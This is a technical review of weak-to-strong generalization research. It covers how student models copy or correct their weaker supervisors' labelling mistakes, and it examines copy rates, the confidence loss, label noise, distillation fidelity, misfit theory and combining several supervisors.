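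On average the supervisors got about 21% of the questions wrong. Combining the averages, the students repeated roughly 60% of those mistakes, and the ceiling models made about 52% of them too. These estimates are rough because averages over different datasets don't combine exactly, but they suggest that most of the students' high copy rate came from questions they would have got wrong anyway.

Even the 28% is probably partly due to chance. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of a model's answers. So even when the ceiling model avoided a mistake, the student could have made it without learning it from the supervisor.

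Students copied more on the questions they had trained on, where they repeated about 44% of the mistakes that only the supervisor made. An experimenter who wants to know what the student will do on new questions should measure copying on those.

Recording only a model's most likely answer can also hide copying. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained students on supervisors that left the last item off a list in about a fifth of their outputs, and some students copied the mistake. A Qwen3 student made it only when its answers were sampled at random from its probabilities, and not when it always produced its most likely next word.

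### Whether larger students copy less

Burns and colleagues measured agreement between student and supervisor in their 2023 experiments on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling. Under naive training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have shared some of their supervisors' mistakes.

They then looked at the questions the supervisor got wrong and found that larger students repeated fewer of its mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised them because a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels, and they had not used early stopping to prevent that. They suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

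However, this was a raw copy rate, which should fall with size even if larger students imitate just as much, because larger models make fewer of those mistakes on their own. Suppose a small student repeats 70% of its supervisor's mistakes and its ceiling model makes 50% of them, while a large student repeats 45% and its ceiling model makes 20%. The copy rate falls by 25 points, but the excess copy rate rises from 20 points to 25.

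More recent evidence is mixed. Goel and colleagues compared three students on the supervisor's mistakes that the ceiling model avoided. The 9-billion-parameter student copied the most and the 7-billion-parameter student the fewest with all four supervisors, but the differences were only a few points. The students also came from different model families, so size may not be the reason.

Li and colleagues compared students from a single model family, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They deliberately trained a supervisor larger than all three to make the mistake, so their setup differs somewhat from weak-to-strong training. In one method, the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its word-by-word predictions towards the supervisor's. The student's error rate rose by 19.7, 16.4 and 14.8 points, from the smallest student to the largest. In another method, the students trained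 on answers the supervisor had written, and the increases were 20.5, 23.2 and 22.6 points. The second method is closer to ordinary weak-to-strong training, and under it the two larger students did not copy the mistake less than the smallest one.

### Overfitting to the supervisor's labels

How long the student trains may matter more than its size. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. The student seems to have been learning the supervisor's systematic mistakes. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen repeatedly, can't explain the drop, because the student had not yet started a second pass through the data.

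On the language tasks, stopping training when the student performed best against ground truth gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. For reward modelling, it was about 5 points higher. These differences roughly indicate how much performance the students lost by continuing to fit the supervisor's labels.

Yao, Yang and colleagues deliberately trained their students for longer. The students learned to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred as more harmless, using labels from the smallest model in the same family. With more passes through the data, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, ended up less accurate than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base (90.95%), so it must have made some mistakes that it did not copy from the supervisor.

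More data may have the same effect as more passes. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (word fragments) of data from a supervisor. Students larger than their supervisor outperformed it only when the data was limited. With enough data, their prediction error rose again until it matched the supervisor's.

The imitation explanation predicts this, although neither paper counted copied mistakes. The finding that larger students copy less probably holds for short fine-tuning runs on limited labels, but there is little reason to expect the same of students that train much longer.

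Shi and colleagues also blame overfitting for the poor results of naive training on mathematics, where their Llama 3 student recovered only 7% of the gap on school problems and 36% on harder ones. To remove wrong labels, they had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which it usually gave the same answer. This raised the share of the gap recovered on the school problems to 99%. Then they had the trained student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained a fresh student on everything they had kept. The share recovered reached about 120% on both sets of problems.

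These gains are large but weak evidence about copying. A PGR above 100% means the student beat the ceiling model, so at least part of the improvement must have come from something other than avoiding the supervisor's mistakes. Filtering also changes which questions the student learns from. The strictest filter lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and strict filtering eventually made the student worse. A student trained on fewer wrong labels might also still copy the ones that remain.

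EleutherAI got worse results with a different filter. It trained a simple classifier on the student's internal activations and removed the examples on which the classifier disagreed most strongly with the supervisor, usually 10% of the data. Students trained on the rest did worse than students trained on all of it.

### The confidence loss

The best-known way to discourage copying is the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced. In naive training, the loss is the cross-entropy (CE) between the student's prediction and the supervisor's label, which penalises the student for giving low probability to what the label says. The confidence loss adds a second term:

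$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's prediction for input $x$, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's label, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes if it is above a threshold $t$ and to no otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $\hat f_t(x)$ counts.

The effect is the same as training on an average of the supervisor's label and the student's rounded prediction. Suppose the woman with the photographs gives a cow on a beach a 70% chance of being a camel, while the student predicts that it is probably a cow, which rounds to a 0% chance of a camel. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the student trains towards a 35% chance of a camel instead of 70%, so the training now favours "cow". EleutherAI set the rounding threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so that about half of them round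 each way. This should make the student less likely to drift towards giving the same answer to everything.

For the smallest supervisor and largest student on the language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, students were right more often than they agreed with their supervisor, which on yes/no questions means they copied fewer than half of its mistakes. Students also overfit less. When the gap between the models was large, using ground truth instead of the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under naive training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

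The confidence loss makes the student more confident in its existing predictions, so it only helps if those predictions are mostly right. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive training. With an 8-billion-parameter student, EleutherAI found that it beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI estimates that the confidence loss also made little difference for models of about this size in the original experiments.

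## Which kinds of mistake students pick up from labels

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students that copy very different shares of their mistakes. This is hard to see with real supervisors, because a more accurate one usually makes different kinds of mistakes as well as fewer. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues therefore used artificial labels, keeping the number of wrong labels fixed and changing only which ones were wrong.

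### Predictable and random mistakes

In their first experiment, Burns and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations without changing the model. They ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions, and recorded the numbers (features) it computed for each one. Each supervisor was a probe that could use only some of these features. The student was a probe that could use all of the supervisor's features and more, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features, or do better by using them. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then had them label another 13,000 to train the students.

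The students barely improved on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with their supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned many of its mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data was limited and the training included mild regularisation.

Burns and colleagues then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping ground-truth answers until the labels were only as accurate as the first supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. The flips followed no pattern that the students could learn, so their effects largely averaged out.

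Ordinary weak-to-strong training probably falls between these two extremes. The supervisor's mistakes should be harder to copy than those in the first condition, because the student isn't built as an extension of its supervisor, but easier to copy than random flips, because they follow some pattern.

### Adding noise to a predictable supervisor

In a third condition, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped various shares of the labels from a probe that used 300 features. The student, which used all the features, ended up about as accurate as the probe itself. It had filtered out the added noise but kept the probe's own mistakes.

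This result is relevant to any plan to prevent imitation by obscuring the supervisor, such as Ansh's suggestion of adding noise to an AI-assisted supervisor's labels. If each label flips with probability $r$, and $r$ is below one half, the label still matches the supervisor's original answer more often than not. The best prediction of any label is therefore still the supervisor's answer, even where that answer is wrong, so noise only delays imitation.

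Added noise can also make copying look like improvement. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and the experimenter flips a fifth of its labels, which leaves them 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% accurate. A student that copies the original supervisor perfectly scores 80%. If the ceiling model scores 90%, the student's PGR is 12/22, or 55%, when measured against the noisy labels, but zero when measured against the original ones.

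Burns and colleagues also added random noise to the labels of real supervisors. The students matched those labels less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end. A loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels didn't help either. The researchers hadn't tuned these methods carefully, so the negative results are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the experiment on probes.

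### Six patterns of mistake

The next experiment went back to fine-tuning whole language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues prepared six sets of labels with the same accuracy. One came from a real supervisor. For the other five, they started from ground truth and flipped the labels of:

- questions chosen at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
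- the questions that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

The students' performance varied widely between patterns of wrong labels, although the share of wrong labels was the same. With a real supervisor's labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students picked up the mistakes much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

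Some theory supports the first of these patterns. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small image-recognition network trained on a simpler network's labels. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but they observed that further training could make it worse again. The best time to stop therefore depends on the kind of mistake. A stopping point that protects a student from a real supervisor's mistakes could be far too late to prevent it from learning a rule as simple as "get the long questions wrong".

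### When the student can read the supervisor's answer

Burns and colleagues also tested a case where imitating the supervisor is very easy. They ended every question by stating the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asking what the student thought. The student could then fit its training labels perfectly by repeating one word from the prompt.

| | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the supervisor's answer in the prompt |
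|---|---|---|
| Naive training | about 0.2 | 0.002 (± 0.003) |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 (± 0.108) |

Under naive training, students gained essentially nothing over their supervisors. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but most of its benefit disappeared.

This is an extreme case, since a real student has to work out what its supervisor would say. But it suggests that the good results in the main experiments depended partly on the students being poor imitators, and students of human supervisors may be better ones. The result also matters for anyone giving the supervisor AI help, because if that help, such as a critic's verdict, also appears in the student's input, the student may be able to read the label directly from it.

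### What research on noisy labels found

Researchers studied wrong labels long before the term "weak-to-strong generalization" existed, mostly because large image datasets contain many of them. They distinguish mistakes that are completely random, mistakes that depend on the correct answer, and mistakes that depend on the particular input. Networks still learn very well from labels with the first two kinds of mistake.

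Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when most of their training labels are random. When they added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, only about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with 10.1 by chance. A convolutional network trained on this data still got 91% of test images right. Networks needed more correct labels as the proportion of random ones grew. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50.

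Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong labels more likely than others, depending on the correct digit. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, the networks did about as well as with purely random labels until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. So if a labeller calls a random 30% of cows camels, a student should still learn to label cows correctly, because most cows have the right label.

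Mistakes that depend on the input do much more harm than random ones. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) also used handwritten digits and gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on test images when the wrong labels were spread at random, but only about 80%, the same accuracy as the labels, when they were concentrated in groups of similar images. In weak-to-strong terms, the network trained on concentrated mistakes had a PGR of roughly zero.

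Their explanation is that a network's prediction for a new image tends to be the most common label among the training images it represents as similar. Random mistakes are a minority in almost every group of similar images, so they rarely determine the prediction. But the woman who calls every cow on a beach a camel makes all her mistakes on similar images. "Camel" is therefore the most common label in that group, and the network predicts it for new images of cows on beaches, even if these mistakes are a tiny share of her labels overall.

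Drory and colleagues also found that the probabilities a network gives to different answers roughly match the mix of labels on nearby training examples. This may explain why one of the language models in Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments showed its supervisor's mistake only under random sampling. If the model couldn't predict when its supervisor would leave an item off a list, it would learn to leave items off about as often as the supervisor did, but always choosing the most likely word would hide this. A mistake that appears in a minority of labels can therefore disappear from a yes/no classifier's answers and still show up in generated text.

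The studies by Rolnick and Drory trained image networks from scratch, without pretraining that could bias them towards the truth. A pretrained student may resist concentrated mistakes better than these networks did. But the experiments on language models gave similar results. Random mistakes do little lasting damage, and students quickly learn mistakes that follow an easy rule.

### How closely networks copy other networks

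Students of real supervisors also fail to copy many mistakes that do follow a pattern. The best evidence on why comes from knowledge distillation, in which developers train a student network to reproduce a supervisor network's outputs, usually to get a smaller network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely students matched their supervisors. They often gave the student the same architecture as its supervisor, so that a lack of capacity couldn't explain a mismatch.

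When Stanton and colleagues used a small network and handwritten digits, the student and supervisor agreed on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and photographs in 100 categories, they agreed on less than 80%, even after the researchers added many synthetic images to the training set. More training helped only a little. In a simplified version of the experiment, agreement on the training images themselves was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

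A perfect copy was possible, because the student could have had the same weights as its supervisor. To test whether training could find that copy, Stanton and colleagues started students at a mixture of random weights and the supervisor's final weights. With up to 25% of the supervisor's weights in the mixture, training settled on a noticeably different network, but at 37.5% the student became an almost perfect copy. They conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, because training gets stuck before it reaches the solution that matches the supervisor.

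This fits the suggestion by Burns and colleagues that large pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones. It is not very reassuring, though, because a student that fails to copy its supervisor for this reason isn't necessarily reporting the truth, and a better training procedure might make the errors easier to fit. Low overall agreement also doesn't show which mistakes the student didn't copy. A student could fail to match thousands of odd, unrelated answers and still learn the rule about cows on beaches.

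As a control, Stanton and colleagues also trained a second student on a different supervisor and checked how often it agreed with the first supervisor. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained on the first supervisor's outputs. Much of that student's agreement therefore had little to do with copying.

Whether closer copying helps depends on how good the supervisor is. A student with the same architecture as its supervisor beat the supervisor when it had little data, but lost this advantage as more data made it a closer copy. When the supervisor was a more accurate group of three networks, closer copying slightly improved the student. But *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, with small datasets, students gained more from distillation the more closely they matched their supervisors, even with identical architectures. Both findings make sense if copying passes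 on correct answers as well as mistakes, because a student with very little data still has many correct answers to learn.

### Mistakes that a student can't fit

Optimisation aside, a student might fail to copy a mistake because doing so would force it to make other mistakes on questions where the supervisor was right. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a theory on this idea and tested it on film reviews.

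The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The rule mislabels a negative review that contains the phrase "an incredible waste of time", but the review has many possible paraphrases, and the rule labels some of them correctly. If a student gives the same answer to a review and its paraphrases, it can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, which would make it fit the labels worse overall.

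The theory measures how strongly this effect protects the student with a number $c$, called expansion. Suppose the student is right on some share of the correctly labelled reviews. The neighbours of those reviews (here, their paraphrases) must then make up at least $c$ times that share of the mislabelled ones. A high $c$ means that mislabelled reviews generally have correctly labelled neighbours. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some further conditions, the theory gives

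$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate and the disagreement is how often student and supervisor differ. The student is guaranteed to beat its supervisor if they disagree on less than $\tfrac{3}{2}c\alpha$ of the reviews.

Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. The results below cover the reviews that the rule had labelled, and the student's figures are the worst of five runs.

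| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion ($c$) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Disagreement | 12% | 29% |
| Disagreement needed for a guarantee | below 14% | below 25% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews and made slightly more mistakes than its supervisor on positive ones. These figures imply that it copied roughly one in seven of the mistakes on negative reviews and three in five of those on positive reviews. These fractions are approximate because the worst figures may come from different runs. A single copy rate for the whole test would hide the fact that the same student, trained once on one supervisor's labels, can correct one group of mistakes and copy another.

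What a student learns from labels depends as much on the student as on the supervisor. A student that only counts words could copy the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but it would learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word. The SentenceBERT student did learn something about those reviews, which the rule left unlabelled. Its error rates were at most 16% on the negative ones and 29% on the positive ones. This suggests that a student can still be useful on questions its supervisor leaves unlabelled.

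The theory also suggests that the protection should fail when the student doesn't treat mislabelled inputs like their correctly labelled neighbours. For example, if a student represents "cow on a beach" as clearly separate from "cow in a pasture", it can learn the wrong answer for one without affecting the other.

### How misfit relates to improvement

If a student can't fit some of its supervisor's mistakes, the amount it fails to fit should indicate how much it has improved. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a version of this for tasks with numerical answers, measuring both error and disagreement as average squared difference. It shows that the student improves on its supervisor by at least the *misfit*, which is the disagreement that remains between them after training. This is the earlier bound on disagreement with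 a residual of zero.

The proof treats each possible set of answers as a point in space. The student can reach some region of this space, and training moves it to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. If the truth also lies in the region, and the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The bound then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

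If the region is a flat plane through the origin, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the improvement equals the misfit. Li and Cai's formula for linear students gives the same answer in this case. For example, if the supervisor's squared error is 10 and the student can represent the truth and 2 units of that error, the student ends with an error of 2, and the misfit and the improvement are both 8.

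This helps explain the probe experiments. A student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly had almost no misfit, and so almost nothing to gain. Random flips don't match any rule a student could learn, so with enough labels nearly all of the error becomes misfit. The original theorem doesn't cover the yes/no questions that probes answer, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification with cross-entropy.

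Charikar and colleagues found that improvement and misfit were almost equal in simulations and in predictions of the properties of molecules. They suggest choosing between supervisors by subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picking the student with the lowest result. In a test with eight supervisors on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best student. The students' actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the rule's estimates, which ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, so the rule was better at ranking students than at predicting their errors. It also requires some ground truth to measure the supervisors' errors.

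A large misfit can also mean that the student is worse than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched how much worse the student was. The disagreement could look the same in both cases, but they differed in whether the student was capable of representing the truth.

Lang and colleagues' guarantee requires the student to disagree little with its labels, whereas Charikar and colleagues' theorem predicts more improvement when the disagreement is greater. But misfit in that theorem means only the disagreement that remains once the student has fitted the labels as well as it can. Under either theory, disagreement that the student could have avoided, for example by training for more than a few steps, isn't evidence of improvement.

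### Whether the student needs any advantage

Most theories of weak-to-strong generalization give the student some advantage over its supervisor. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform its supervisor because its regularisation compensates for the supervisor's lack of it, or because its pretraining lets it learn features that the supervisor can't capture. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that the student doesn't need any such advantage in at least one simple model.

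In that model, supervisor and student are identical linear models, trained by the same rule until they fit their data perfectly. The supervisor learns from noisy examples, and the student learns from the supervisor's labels on new inputs. If the student has at least as many labels as the model has dimensions, it becomes an exact copy. Fewer labels don't determine every dimension, so the student keeps only part of what the supervisor learned, and it tends to keep more in directions where the inputs vary a lot. If the supervisor's errors are mostly in the other directions, the student loses more of the error than of the true signal and becomes more accurate than its supervisor. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, error and signal shrink together, and the student does no better than its supervisor.

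In one simulation with 400 dimensions, students were worse than their supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, until the advantage disappeared at 400 labels. In another, with noisier data and differently distributed inputs, students were better than their supervisor with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

The paper also studies a model in which supervisor and student see the inputs through different random features. In this model, the student did need more features than its supervisor, but having more was not enough. When the number of labels was the tighter limit, too many labels made the student copy its supervisor's errors, as before, but when the number of features was the tighter limit, extra labels did no harm. In a related result for linear models, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student inherits its supervisor's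 error in the directions it has learned and greatly reduces it in the rest.

These results come from linear models, and the exact thresholds won't carry over to language models. But they show that a student can beat its supervisor without better information about the truth, just because it had too few labels to copy all the supervisor's mistakes. This makes it harder to compare supervisors. AI-assisted labels may cost more than ordinary ones, so an experimenter might collect fewer of them. If a student trained on them then copies fewer mistakes, the smaller number of labels could be the reason.

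### Judging the mistakes that remain

Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of its labels wrong. Half of these mistakes are random, and half follow a pattern that the student can learn. Method A strengthens the supervisor by removing 10 points of random mistakes, perhaps by giving a tired labeller more breaks. Method B removes 10 points of learnable mistakes, perhaps by teaching her to ignore the background. In the simplest case, where the student averages out every random mistake and copies every learnable one, the results would be:

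| | Random mistakes | Learnable mistakes | Label accuracy | Mistakes the student copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original supervisor | 15% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Method A | 5% | 15% | 80% | 15% |
| Method B | 15% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

Both methods raise label accuracy to 80%, but only method B improves the student. Real students don't average out all random mistakes, especially with few labels, and they fail to copy many learnable ones. Still, anyone comparing ways to strengthen a supervisor should look at which mistakes each one leaves in the labels, as well as how many. If some correct labels are available, one way to check is to train a separate model to predict which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. The better it predicts errors on new inputs, the more of the remaining mistakes a student could learn.

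## Combining several supervisors

Suppose five people label the same yes/no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.7^{i}\,0.3^{5-i} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The vote raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, although nobody has learned anything new.

Now suppose that all five make the same mistake on 15% of the questions, perhaps because they all judge animals by the background. They err independently on the other 85%, and each is still right 70% of the time overall. The vote corrects none of the shared mistakes but most of the independent ones, which make it wrong on only 3.5% of the questions, so its accuracy is 81.5%. The shared mistakes rise from half of each person's mistakes to 81% of the vote's.

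This matters because a student probably learns the shared errors. If five people who never confer all mislabel the same photograph, something in the photograph probably misled them, and a student can learn what it was. Suppose the student copies all the shared errors, averages out the independent ones and makes no mistakes of its own:

| | One supervisor | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 70% | 81.5% |
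| Student accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Copy rate | 50% | 81% |
| PGR (with a perfect ceiling model) | 50% | 19% |

The vote removed only mistakes that the student would have averaged out anyway. The two students are equally good, and their copy rates and PGRs differ only because the second supervisor is better.

Pooling helps the student more when more of the supervisors' mistakes are systematic but not shared. One labeller might go by the background, another by the colour of the coat and a third by the size of the animal. A student trained on any one of them would learn that labeller's habit, but a vote would usually overrule it. If all the independent mistakes in the example were of this kind, a student that copied everything learnable would be right 70% of the time with one supervisor and 81.5% with the vote.

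### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share a lot of mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this overlap would occur between any two test-takers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

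Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. If this holds for supervisors, combining them will help less as they get better.

For yes/no labels, the more useful measure is how often models are wrong on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same questions.

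A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of supervisors and $\bar\phi$ is their average error correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more such models could not raise that above 2.6. The five-person example has a fairly realistic error correlation of 0.41.

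The formula for the effective number of votes describes how much the supervisors' average error varies from question to question, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. The five people in the example count as only 1.9 votes, but their majority is right more often (81.5%) than the majority of three independent people (78.4%).

Kohli's panel was also disappointing in practice. On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On three other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although identifying the best model requires ground truth. Removing a model improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer.

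Rewording the prompts and sampling more randomly barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Pairs of models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its panel was worth about 2.6 votes by the same formula, but it outperformed every individual judge. Adding a new model family to a panel therefore probably helps more than adding a new prompt.

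People's mistakes may be more independent than models'. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. But this comparison overstates people's independence, because a mistake that most of the annotators made would count as the right answer. It therefore misses the errors that most people share, which are the ones a panel of human supervisors would pass on to a student.

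### Pooling the labels

Several experiments have trained students on combined supervisors. Those described here measured accuracy or a similar score, sometimes with PGR, but none counted copied mistakes. When a paper gives the accuracy of both the combined supervisor and its student, we can still compare how much each gained from the combination. The student should improve along with the supervisor if combining fixes mistakes the student was copying, but only the supervisor will improve if the student was already correcting those mistakes.

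*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 models on yes/no science questions. Its main method was bagging, in which each supervisor trains on a different random sample of the same data and the supervisors then vote. It also tried boosting, which trains supervisors one after another, each focusing on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

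Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted boosting to models that write text. Each new supervisor trains mostly on the individual tokens that the previous ones predicted wrongly. To label a question, the method adds up the supervisors' probabilities for each next token, giving supervisor $t$ the weight

$$\alpha_t = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t} - \log\frac{1-\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_0}$$

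where $\varepsilon_t$ is its error rate on the reweighted training tokens and $\varepsilon_0$ is the error rate of the model before any fine-tuning. A supervisor gets a positive weight only if it makes fewer errors than the original model, and training stops when a new one doesn't. The supervisors were up to five Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters, and the student had 7 billion.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The students in the first three rows are GPT-2-XL.

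| | One supervisor | Its student | Combined supervisor | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues, bagging 17 small models | 66.1 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Same, bagging 7 medium models | 69.4 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| Same, gradient boosting of small models | 68.5 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, school science questions (ARC) | 54.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 58.7 |
| Same, cause-and-effect questions (Quartz) | 81.3 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 88.1 |
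| Same, mathematics | 61.7 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 65.0 |

In the first row, bagging made the supervisor 2.8 points more accurate but did not improve the student, so the student, which had beaten the single supervisor, fell slightly short of the combined one. We would expect this if bagging mostly removed mistakes that the student was already averaging out. That is plausible because the 17 supervisors were copies of one model trained on overlapping data. With medium-sized supervisors, the student did beat the combined supervisor, but bagging improved the student less than half as much as it improved the supervisor.

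These differences are small, however. The test set had 2,000 question-answer pairs, so each score has a standard error of about one point. A single small supervisor's accuracy also differs by 2.4 points between the bagging and boosting experiments, nearly as much as bagging added.

Sang and colleagues also found a case where a more accurate combination of supervisors produced a less accurate student. They combined classifiers that read different layers of a single medium-sized model. This combination was right 71.9% of the time, against 71.4% for bagging, but its GPT-2-XL student reached 73.1%, against 73.8% for the student trained with bagging. They suggest this happened because the bagged supervisors were more diverse, but the gap is too small to be conclusive.

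In the three experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the students gained 65% to 93% as much from boosting as their supervisors did. So boosting seems to have fixed many mistakes that the students had been copying. Boosting might be expected to do this, because a supervisor's systematic mistakes are the ones that recur in its training data, and each new supervisor concentrates on them. But Sang and colleagues got little from boosting, perhaps because their later supervisors were very poor. With the AdaBoost method, the third supervisor was right only 52% of the time.

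Agrawal and colleagues also made the task easier for the student by training it on the supervisors' ground-truth data as well as on their labels. The student beat the combined supervisor in all nine comparisons, including six where the test questions were harder than the supervisors' training questions or came from another dataset. On hard mathematics questions, the student scored 59.7% and the combined supervisor 37.0%. Much of a gap that large probably comes from the student's own ability and the ground-truth labels.

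Supervisors with different origins might complement each other better than copies of one model. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined five models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters, to train a Qwen student with 7 billion. The supervisors were 68.5% to 73.1% accurate on the same kind of science questions, and the ceiling model was 89.8% accurate.

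In the simplest version, the student trains on every supervisor's labels, and its loss is averaged over them. In the Bayesian version, the student predicts how the supervisors' answers are distributed instead of a single probability. Its output can indicate strong evidence for "yes", strong evidence for "no" or little evidence either way. A penalty lowers the evidence it assigns to answers that the labels contradict.

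| | Without the confidence loss | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best student of a single supervisor | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, average loss | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Training with five supervisors beat training with the best single one, by up to 2.3 points, but only with the confidence loss, which rewards the student for favoring its own predictions. The student may need to give weight to its own predictions before it can make use of disagreement among its supervisors. With only three supervisors, the average-loss method did worse than training with the best single supervisor.

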